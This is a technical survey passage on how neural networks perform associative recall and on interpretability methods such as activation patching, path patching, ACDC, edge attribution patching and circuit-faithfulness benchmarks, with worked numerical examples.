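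Koren and colleagues got the same result on 16 pairs. They first removed a one-layer Mamba's gate, its activation function and the decay that makes the state fade. Accuracy stayed at 100%. Reducing the window to one then lowered accuracy to 6%, which is what guessing among the 16 values would give.

That last drop was inevitable because, without the convolution, the content and both addresses at each position come from a single token, and without decay, the state is a sum over tokens. "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" therefore produce exactly the same state. In a full Mamba, however, the decay at each step depends on the current token, so how much of the C remains in the state can depend on whether a 3 or a 2 comes next. In principle, the state could then retain some information about the pairing.

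Full networks can learn the task this way. Okpekpe and Orvieto, who searched learning rates finely and trained for 50 passes over the data, got 98% on multi-query recall from a one-layer Mamba without its convolution, against 99% with it. In a one-layer transformer, applying the convolution they added to only the attention keys or only the attention values was enough to raise accuracy from 2% to 99%. Applying it to only the queries had no effect, which makes sense, because changing the last position's query does not connect the 3 with the C before it.

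Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, addressed the disagreement using small one-layer networks, each with a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32 key-value pairs to recall, removing the convolution from a version of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, cut accuracy from 59% to 15%, and the best of three learning rates raised that only to 17%. Removing the convolution from a gated version of DeltaNet, which erases the old value stored under a key before writing a new one, cut accuracy from 98% to 52% at the standard learning rate. With tuning, this network reached 87% without the convolution and 99.9% with it.

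Poor tuning can therefore account for part of the loss attributed to a missing convolution, and how much depends on the design. The size of the state also matters. Boesch and Wee found that all their designs solved every setting with vectors of 128 numbers instead of 32, which may help explain Okpekpe and Orvieto's success with Mamba. The safest reading is that the convolution makes recall much easier to learn, and that some small networks do not learn it without one.

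All these researchers removed the convolution before training, so the network could learn another method. Removing a part from a trained network instead tests whether the method it has already learned uses that part.

### When key and value are not neighbours

Ordinary recall favours a short convolution, because the value always comes right after its key. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between key and value varies. They had in mind sentences such as "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where a reader can connect John with chicken however many words separate them.

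The inputs come from a random grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into strings of further symbols. The last token a rule produces is the parent of everything else the rule produces. If one rule gives "X c a" and another expands X into "d b", the string is "d b c a". The parent of d is b, and the parent of both b and c is a. The query is a token, and the network has to give its parent, so the child serves as the key and the parent as the value. The answer for c is the next token, but the answer for b is two places along, so a fixed shift cannot handle both.

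The main experiment used 20 different tokens and rules that produce at most five symbols. Mamba matched or beat every other design at every width. Restoration mostly worked at the same positions as before, which were the value for transformers and Based, and the key or the query for Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena and H3. BaseConv, which had failed at ordinary recall, learned this task and held the pairing at the value.

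Mamba also learned Treecall without its convolution. At width 256 it scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%, but below Mamba with the convolution. The answer was now recovered mainly at the value. With no convolution to combine parent and child within a layer, the network spread the work over two layers, as a transformer does, and the first layer's state space model did the job of the previous-token head. Where Mamba holds the pairing therefore depends on the task and on which parts are available during training.

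Treecall is a less clean test than ordinary recall because the grammar makes some parents more likely than others for a given child. A network can learn these tendencies and guess well without looking anything up. The probability of the right answer stayed well above zero even after the researchers corrupted the key, and a one-layer transformer, which fails at ordinary recall, got 74.69% of Treecall queries right.

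Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible query-answer combinations out of training to test how much the models relied on memorisation. A transformer of width 256 got 95.62% right on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones, so memorisation accounted for part of the score. But restoration worked at the same positions for new combinations as for familiar ones in every design except BaseConv, where the pairing at the value largely disappeared on new combinations.

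## What the MLP layers contribute

Elhage, Singh and their colleagues showed with attention-only networks that plain recall does not need MLP layers. Muşat and colleagues left these layers out because they considered them neither necessary nor useful for the task.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the MLP layers' weights at their random starting values and trained the rest of the network. With up to 30 pairs in the list, this network answered 100% of recall queries correctly, the same as an ordinary transformer. The researchers also tested memorisation of 262,144 fixed key-value pairs, with each value drawn at random from 512 possibilities. The ordinary transformer learned them all, while the network with frozen MLP layers learned 19%.

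Freezing the MLP layers halved the number of trainable weights, which was bound to reduce storage, but the amount stored per trainable weight also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13. Storage also depended on attention. When Dong and colleagues froze only the query and key weights, about 8% of the total, the network memorised 69% of the pairs, though it still scored 97% on recall and formed induction heads. Recall broke down only when they replaced the attention weights with random ones that were the same for every input, which cut it to 11%.

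MLP layers matter much more for recalling memorised pairs than for recalling pairs in the input. They can also transform a symbol before the lookup, and they can carry signals that attention could carry by itself.

### How a weight matrix stores pairs

Suppose a network has to remember that A always goes with 2 and C always goes with 3. Let $u_A$ and $u_C$ be the vectors for the keys, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ the vectors for the values. The outer product $v u^\top$ is a matrix that turns any input $x$ into $v\,(u \cdot x)$, which is the vector $v$ scaled by how well $x$ matches $u$. Adding one outer product per pair gives a matrix that stores both:

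$$W = v_2 u_A^\top + v_3 u_C^\top, \qquad W u_C = v_2\,(u_A \cdot u_C) + v_3\,(u_C \cdot u_C).$$

If the key vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, $W u_C$ is exactly $v_3$. Such a matrix is called an associative memory.

The key vectors do not have to be at right angles. Take $u_A = (1, 0)$ and $u_C = (0, 1)$, and add a third pair, D with 1, where $u_D = (0.6, 0.8)$. With one output row for each of the values 1, 2 and 3, in that order,

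$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W u_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The highest score is still for 3, although the score for 1 is close. The other two keys also give the right answer, so the matrix stores three pairs with keys of only two numbers each.

The key matrix of an induction head has the same form, but it matches each token with a copy of itself. It therefore stores a rule for comparing tokens and contains no facts about which value goes with which key.

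*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, a $d \times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ associations between random vectors, and an MLP layer with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$. Both capacities are roughly proportional to the number of weights. When the matrix is a plain sum of outer products, the 2024 proof requires $d^2 \gg n(\log n)^4$ to store $n$ associations, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026).

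Attention heads also contain matrices that can store facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can answer every question in a synthetic fact-recall task if either layer has enough weights. The number needed is proportional to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The network can store the facts in the value matrices, in the MLP layer, or partly in each, so capacity alone does not explain why trained networks tend to use the MLP layers.

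### When recall competes with a memorised association

Predicting ordinary text requires knowing which words usually follow others in any text and which word pairs recur within the current document. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) imitated this with sequences in which most tokens followed the previous token with fixed probabilities, called global bigrams. After certain trigger tokens, the next token depended on the sequence instead. A two-layer transformer learned the global bigrams quickly and more slowly developed an induction head to predict the sequence-specific tokens.

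Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a task in which the two kinds of knowledge favored different predictions. In each sequence, one particular token followed the trigger half of the time, and the network had to identify that token from the sequence. A filler token, the same in every sequence, followed the trigger the other half of the time. Each sequence ended with the trigger, so the best prediction gave each of these two tokens a probability of one half.

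The trained two-layer transformer predicted the filler about half the time. When the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the token specific to the sequence rose to about 0.98. Removing the layer eliminated the memorised association but left recall intact.

This result occurs because the MLP layer and the induction head both add to the output logits. At the last position, the trigger is always present in the residual stream, so the MLP layer raises the logit of the filler. The induction head raises the logit of the token it retrieves from earlier in the sequence. If these two logits are equal and all others are low, each token gets a probability of one half. Without the MLP layer, the retrieved token gets nearly all the probability. A test that counted only this token as correct would show an improvement, even though the full network's predictions were right for its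 training data.

The induction head had also learned to attend to the sequence-specific token when it followed a trigger and to ignore the filler. A network trained without fillers attended to every token that followed a trigger, but became selective when Chen and colleagues trained it further on sequences with fillers.

They explain the division of labour by analysing the first step of training in a simplified one-layer model. After one step, the MLP layer's logits favour the filler by an amount proportional to how often it follows the trigger. In the attention layer, this signal is smaller by a factor of $N$, the number of ordinary tokens, and becomes reliable only when the number of training sequences is at least proportional to $N$. This is because the MLP layer receives the trigger directly, while untrained attention averages over the whole sequence. In their experiments, the network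 predicted the filler almost every time after about five training steps, well before it could do recall.

Without any MLP layers, the value matrix learned both kinds of association. It stored the filler in separate directions, those with the smallest singular values, where the matrix has the least effect. Removing these directions left clean recall when fillers were not too common. Where a network stores a memorised association therefore depends on which parts it had during training, as the location of the pairing did in Mamba.

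Wang and Sato constructed a transformer that adds the contributions of the induction head and the MLP layer. For a query $q$, the logit of a token $v$ is the induction head's attention to $v$ plus $\log \pi(v \mid q)$, where $\pi$ is the global bigram probability stored in the MLP layer. The attention term is at most 1, whereas a bigram probability of 0.1 contributes about −2.3. Memorised knowledge would therefore often outweigh the list, unless a larger output matrix strengthened the induction head.

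Chen and colleagues looked for the same competition in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Given "Madrid is located in", the model predicted "the" with probability 0.499 and "Spain" with probability 0.079. When they replaced some MLP weights with a simpler approximation that kept only the strongest directions, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. This supports the idea that MLP layers hold generic associations such as "in the". But it does not show that attention alone produced the answer. "Spain" is not in the prompt, so the model must have learned in training that Madrid is in Spain, and it retained that fact after the replacement.

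The benefit was also uneven on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same treatment raised Phi-3's score from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, it lowered the score from 82.7% to 82.3%.

### Changing the symbol before the lookup

Some recall tasks require the value of a symbol other than the one shown. If the two symbols are always related in the same way, such as the second being the next letter of the alphabet, attention can find the right one, because the key matrix only has to match each token with a different token.

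A conditional change is harder. Suppose that after a plus sign C means C and D means D, while after a minus sign C means D and D means C. If the stream at the last position contains the symbol and the sign as a sum of two vectors, an attention head's score for a key $k$ in the list is also a sum, $s(\text{symbol}, k) + t(\text{sign}, k)$. To find the right key in all four cases, the head would need

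$$\begin{aligned}
s(C,C) + t(+,C) &> s(C,D) + t(+,D),\\
s(D,D) + t(+,D) &> s(D,C) + t(+,C),\\
s(C,D) + t(-,D) &> s(C,C) + t(-,C),\\
s(D,C) + t(-,C) &> s(D,D) + t(-,D).
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the four lines gives the same eight terms on both sides, so they cannot all be true. A single head therefore cannot make this choice from the plain sum.

An MLP layer can easily solve the problem with one hidden unit that responds only when C and the minus sign are both present, and then writes D into the stream for the head to look up. Two attention heads, one for each sign, could also solve it if each attended to a harmless position whenever the other was needed. Khemais's marker task requires a similar choice, and MLP layers are among the components that patching identifies there.

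### Four circuits for predicting Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from such chains. Each layer had one attention head and one MLP, and the vectors had 64 numbers. Before training, they drew $K$ random chains, each with ten possible states. Every training sequence came from one of these chains and was up to 256 states long.

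A network can predict the next state by counting within the sequence, or by recognising which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and using that chain's memorised probabilities. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or the transitions between neighbouring states. The networks used all four of these strategies, depending on $K$ and the stage of training.

Counting transitions is a form of recall in which a key can have several values. If the current state has occurred $n$ times before and state $\tau$ followed it $m$ times, the best estimate of the probability of $\tau$ is

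$$\frac{m + 1}{n + 10},$$

where the 10 is the number of states. A state that followed on six out of ten occasions therefore gets a probability of 0.35. This strategy works for chains the network has never seen. Recognising the chain needs a shorter sequence, but works only for the chains in the training set.

To find the circuit for each strategy, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections, or edges, between components. They ablated one edge at a time by replacing the vector that passed along it with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges with a large effect, then ablated all the others at once and adjusted the circuit by adding or removing single edges. The table shows what each component does in the four resulting circuits.

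| Strategy | First attention head | First MLP layer | Second attention head | Second MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count states | Averages the sequence | Turns frequencies into logits | Not used | Not used |
| Recognise chain from states | Averages the sequence | Combines frequencies with the current state | Provides an extra path to the output | Helps retrieve the stored probabilities |
| Count transitions | Copies the previous state | Re-encodes each pair of states | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed | Turns the average into logits |
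| Recognise chain from transitions | Copies the previous state | Encodes each pair nonlinearly | Averages all the pairs | Retrieves the stored probabilities |

### Why memorising the chains takes both MLP layers

To recognise a chain from its transitions, the network has to summarise all the pairs of consecutive states in the sequence. The second attention head does this by averaging, which works only if an MLP layer has encoded each pair first. For example, the repeating sequences ABAB and AABB both contain equal numbers of A and B. If each position only added a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, the two sequences would have the same average over a long sequence. A hidden MLP unit that responds only to A followed by B gives an average of one half for ABAB and one quarter for AABB.

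The second MLP layer receives this average along with the current state and produces the probabilities stored for that chain. Gibson and colleagues tested this by patching the second attention head's output from a sequence produced by one chain into a run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities, so the average determines which chain the network uses.

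Storage capacity also depended mainly on the second MLP and the size of the average. In a minimal model of this circuit, when one hidden layer was removed from the second MLP, memorising stopped being better than counting at one-tenth as many chains. Adding a hidden layer to the first MLP made almost no difference.

The circuit was cleanest in the network trained on 32 chains. In the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the circuit performed poorly on its own, and each added edge helped only a little. Patching the average still worked in both, so they probably used the same general mechanism with additional connections between components.

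### An MLP layer that induction uses but does not need

Transition counting uses an induction circuit, but in Gibson and colleagues' networks the second head's query, keys and values all came mainly from the first MLP layer. The researchers suggest this layer may clean up the representation of each pair or move it to a more convenient set of directions.

The same circuit can form without the first MLP layer. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer without it, with only eight trainable parameters apart from the position biases. Its performance went through the same long plateau and sudden improvement, and it learned to count transitions with an induction circuit. The circuit also formed in a more standard two-layer transformer trained without its first MLP layer.

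Ablating this MLP layer in the original network would therefore interrupt the lookup, even though a network trained without the layer can learn to do it.

The number of chains determined which circuit a network ended up with. With fewer than about 94 chains, networks went from counting states to memorising. With more, they developed an induction circuit, but networks with up to an estimated 7,000 chains would switch to memorising if trained long enough.

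Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP layer the identity of the source chain as input, raised it tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly the second MLP layer's capacity to turn the average into the right probabilities.

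### Does attention retrieve and do MLP layers store?

The common summary "attention retrieves, MLPs store" is not a general rule, because attention can also store information and MLPs can also help retrieve it. It does fit the networks with frozen MLP layers, which could recall but hardly memorise, and the removal of the filler association.

Attention can store associations, as it did when the networks without MLP layers learned the filler. MLP layers can also do most of the retrieval. In Gibson and colleagues' minimal model, the attention step only averages all the pairs, without searching for a match. When the model was trained on enough chains and the average held about 100 numbers (one for each possible transition), it still predicted unfamiliar chains almost as well as ideal transition counting. The second MLP layer had to pick out the relevant transitions from the average.

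Results from pretrained language models also make the slogan hard to defend. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested copying in eight small models by setting the output of the strongest induction head to zero. This did significantly more damage than removing random heads in three of the models, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP from the same layer as the head did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The paper therefore concludes only that induction circuits contribute to copying, and does not claim that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

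The comparison is uneven because it sets a whole MLP layer against one head, and other heads may do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a much larger effect from removing heads as a group. The researchers selected 30 heads in GPT-2 small, including most of its induction heads, and fixed each head's output at its average. This removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads. Copying in GPT-2 small therefore depends on attention, even though removing one head has little effect.

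That experiment left the MLP layers intact, so it does not show that copying works without them. The damage from removing the MLP layer in Pythia-70M also does not show that this layer takes part in the lookup. In Pythia models, the MLP and attention heads in each layer run in parallel, so this MLP layer cannot have been processing the output of the head beside it. It may supply something that later steps of copying need, or removing it may disturb the model's predictions in general. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tracing which later components use its output.

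## Finding the responsible components

A researcher examining a trained recall network does not know in advance which heads copy, which match and which do nothing useful. Researchers usually start with measurements that take little compute to get a list of candidates, then test those candidates with interventions.

### Attention patterns and direct contributions

The least compute-intensive measurement is where each head attends. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, takes the attention a head pays to the position an induction head should read and divides it by what that position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. On 256-token inputs, a head counts as a candidate if the ratio is at least 50, which means that at least about a fifth of its attention goes to that position.

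A head can pass this screen without affecting the answer, or fail it and still contribute. In Pythia 1B, three heads passed, but heads with ratios between 10 and 50 accounted for about 6% of the effect on induction. Xu therefore ablates the candidates and compares the damage with that from ablating other heads in the same layers. In a smaller model that had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, removing four candidates cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

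Another quick measurement uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Leaving normalisation aside, the final matrix is linear, so one can calculate how much head $i$ adds directly to the logit of 3 relative to the logit of 9:

$$s_i = v_i \cdot (w_3 - w_9).$$

Here $v_i$ is the head's output at the last position, and $w_3$ and $w_9$ are the rows of the final matrix for the two answers. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the induction head would score high. The previous-token head would score about zero because it acts at position 4 and affects the answer only through the induction head, yet without it the network does no better than guessing. Measuring direct contributions therefore finds the last components in a circuit but misses the earlier ones.

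In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use direct contributions only to choose which heads to test by intervention.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the network:

1. Run it on a clean input and save the output of every component.
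2. Run it on a corrupted input, which calls for a different answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $\text{LD}$, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. Recovery is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

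Suppose the clean input is the running example and the corrupted one ends in F instead of C, so the answers are 3 and 9. Let the logit difference be 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, a gap of 12. If patching the induction head raises the difference to 4.8, recovery is 10.8/12, or 0.9. A patched value of 7.2 would give a recovery of 1.1, which overshoots the clean run.

Patching the previous-token head in this example gives a recovery of exactly 0. The two inputs differ only in their last token, so the patch replaces the head's output with an identical one. To find this head, one has to change the list, for example by swapping the keys C and F to give "A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C", for which the answer is 9. Restoring the head's clean output then puts the copy of C back at position 4, and the network answers 3 again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation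 patching* that patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two inputs.

Researchers prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because components add to logits. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component always adds 2 to the logit difference. The same contribution raises the probability of the right answer by about 1.5 percentage points when it moves the difference from −6 to −4, but by 46 points when it moves the difference from −1 to 1.

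The logit difference can also be misleading. In the example above, a patch that only disrupts the model's computation, leaving 3 and 9 equally likely, gives a difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits to catch such cases.

The method used to corrupt the input also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda tried both swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's embedding. When they looked for the MLP layers that hold facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend the swap.

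### Restoring a signal and corrupting one

The three runs above restore a clean signal in a corrupted run. The reverse method puts a corrupted output into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests often pick out different components.

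Matching a query to a copied key requires both, so corrupting them one at a time identifies both, while restoring them one at a time identifies neither. For example, the corrupted input "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 F" changes both a key and the query. Restoring the previous-token head brings back the copy of C at position 4, but the query is still F, so the network answers 9. Restoring only the query's embedding also fails, because there is no copied C for it to match. In the clean run, corrupting either one breaks the lookup.

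If either of two heads can do the same job alone, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. If both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the answer back.

Restoring the induction head succeeds in all these examples, even when the previous-token head's output is still corrupted, because the saved output already contains the 3 that the induction head found with the previous-token head's help in the clean run. A recovery of 1 therefore shows that the whole signal passes through a component, but not that the component could do the job without the ones before it. Arora and colleagues also used a restoring test, applied to the stream at one position, to locate the pairing of key and value.

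### Tracing connections

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it. To test one connection, *path patching* limits the change to a chosen receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method, which takes four runs:

1. Run the network on the original input and save all outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save all outputs.
3. Run it on the original input with the sender's corrupted output, holding every other attention head at its original output. Save what the receiver now computes.
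4. Run it on the original input with the receiver's output replaced by the saved one, and measure the logit difference.

The first two runs are reused for every path, so each additional pair of sender and receiver requires two more runs. In the running example, the sender could be the previous-token head and the receiver could be the induction head's attention key.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction. Their network, trained on ordinary web text, had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. One first-layer head looked like a previous-token head, and two second-layer heads looked like induction heads. They corrupted every path into these two heads except those that the standard account gives for an induction head's query,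 key and value, then measured how much the loss changed on each token.

On this scale, 100% means the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The textbook account scored 28.2%. Several first-layer heads attended partly to their own position, which gave the induction heads a second copy of the current token. Allowing for these paths raised the score to 48.6%. Most of the remaining gap seemed to involve the attention key, which also used tokens from before the previous one. The textbook account is right about the main route, but even a small network trained on text uses many others.

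Edge ablation, which Gibson and colleagues used to find their four circuits for Markov chains, is simpler than path patching. It changes one term in the sum that makes up a single component's input. Other components' inputs change only as a result of the change in that component's output.

### Searching for a set of components

A greedy search builds up a set of components, since testing components singly does not show how they work together. The researcher patches each component alone and keeps the one with the highest recovery, then patches each remaining component together with it, keeps the best addition, and repeats until recovery reaches a target. In backward pruning, the researcher then leaves out each member of the set in turn and drops it if recovery stays high enough. In a network with ten components, a search that stops at three needs 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 patched runs, plus three for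 pruning, while testing every combination would need 1,023.

Forward search can miss two components that are useless without each other, because adding either one alone does not raise the score. Starting with all the components and removing one at a time would keep both. But if two components are interchangeable, this method removes whichever is tested first and keeps the other, so the result contains only half of the mechanism.

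Li and colleagues searched for the attention heads responsible for a shift in Pythia-410M's preference between two answers when the counts of two symbols in the prompt changed. They shortlisted 192 of the model's 384 heads by direct contribution, cut these to 48 with single-head interventions, and then searched greedily for a set of up to 12. They scored each set by how much of the shift disappeared when its heads were removed and how much patching recovered. A single head accounted for about 91% of the shift with one ordering of the symbols, but removing 12 heads eliminated only 65.5% with another. Removing random sets matched by size and layer eliminated between 2% and 7%.

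Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the removal of individual connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the corrupted one and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full network. If this distance grows by less than a set threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

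One test of ACDC on GPT-2 small used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model has to complete with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had already found. The method is sensitive to its settings. Each decision depends on the ones before it, and in one experiment the order in which connections were tested changed the result.

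### Gradient approximations and what each method costs

ACDC needs a forward pass for each connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe this cost as exponential in the number of components, but the algorithm tests each connection only once, so the cost grows roughly with the square of that number. It is still high for a large model. Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting every connection at once. For a connection that carries the vector $e$, the estimated change in the measure $L$ is

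$$(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e},$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all connections.

The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly between the two values, which is often untrue. In a four-layer network that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. EAP still did better than ACDC at recovering circuits previously found by hand on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on what remains.

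EAP makes its worst errors where the measure is flat. Suppose a connection carries the number $z$, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the measure is $2z$ up to a ceiling of 1. Corrupting the connection lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 1$ is 0, so EAP gives the connection no importance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). With five steps, at $z$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

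The table shows how much computation one pair of inputs requires. The small network has two layers, each with four heads and an MLP layer. With the query, key and value inputs of each head counted separately, the small network has 110 connections and GPT-2 small has 32,491.

| Method | Small network | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each component | 12 forward passes | 158 forward passes |
| Patch each connection | 112 forward passes | about 32,500 forward passes |
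| ACDC | about 112 forward passes | about 32,500 forward passes |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, five steps | about 7 forward, 5 backward | about 7 forward, 5 backward |

For a small recall network, exact patching is so cheap that there is little reason to approximate it.

### Testing a proposed circuit

A circuit is faithful if the network still behaves the same when only the circuit has clean information. The researcher runs the network on the clean input, replaces every connection outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and calculates

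$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is usually the logit difference and "nothing" means that every connection is corrupted. If the full network scores 6, the fully corrupted one −6 and the circuit 5.4, faithfulness is 0.95.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that restoring the circuit's components in a corrupted run is a weaker test, although it sounds equivalent, because the clean signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Seemingly minor changes, such as replacing whole components instead of connections, could shift the same circuit's score considerably, so a faithfulness score means little without a description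 of how it was measured.

The removal test corrupts the circuit and leaves the rest of the network intact. If the network still answers correctly, something outside the circuit can also perform the task, and the circuit fails the test even if it passed the faithfulness test.

Both tests need a comparison with random circuits of equal size, since removing almost any large part of a network harms its performance. When Li and colleagues removed eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts, accuracy on a natural-language task fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. A network with ten components has only 120 possible sets of three, so a researcher can compare a proposed three-component circuit with all of them.

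*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and all these results hold on new examples. It does not include agreement with a previously found circuit among these criteria. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits could share most of their components with a known circuit and still be less faithful than EAP-IG circuits.

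### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared the search methods on four tasks and several language models. Since any circuit is faithful if it is large enough, *MIB* measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Its main score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over this range, so 0 is best. The table gives the scores for two models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary.

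| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs performed best on average over all tasks. Its scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 on this task across four models. It scored 0.00 on arithmetic and between 0.06 and 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions, but 0.22 on hard science questions. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 throughout.

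Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but far behind on Qwen, which is odd because EAP is only an approximation of it. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, and the effect of corrupting many connections at once can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Networks with known circuits

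A faithful circuit may still not be the one the network uses. To check this, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning a short program into transformer weights, so the program determines what each component does. These weights look nothing like trained ones, which can distort tests. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did badly on two Tracr networks when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

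InterpBench reduces this problem by training a new network to imitate each compiled one. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the training aligns the new network's components with the compiled circuit and penalises any contribution from components outside it. The trained network has realistic weights and a known circuit.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) added eight networks to this collection and tested search methods on 16, after setting aside many with duplicate circuits. The true circuit typically had about 6% of the connections. The table shows how well each method did when it could select no more connections than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of selected connections that are correct, and recall here means the share of correct connections that the method found.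 The last column is the distance score from MIB, over all sizes.

| Method | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | Distance from full faithfulness (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The ranking of methods depended on the scoring rule. EAP-IG was best at telling correct connections from incorrect ones when Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC did better when they used every possible threshold. Their own method, a neural network trained on other networks' circuits, was also competitive on that second measure, but it found only 46% of the correct connections at the true circuit size.

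The learned mask preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC but typically missed more than half of the true circuit. Faithfulness is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. For a recall network, it also makes sense to check that each component does what the five-step account requires, for instance by changing one key and seeing whether the copy at the next position changes too.

### Patching part of a vector

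A component's output may carry several pieces of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the answer through a route the network does not normally use.

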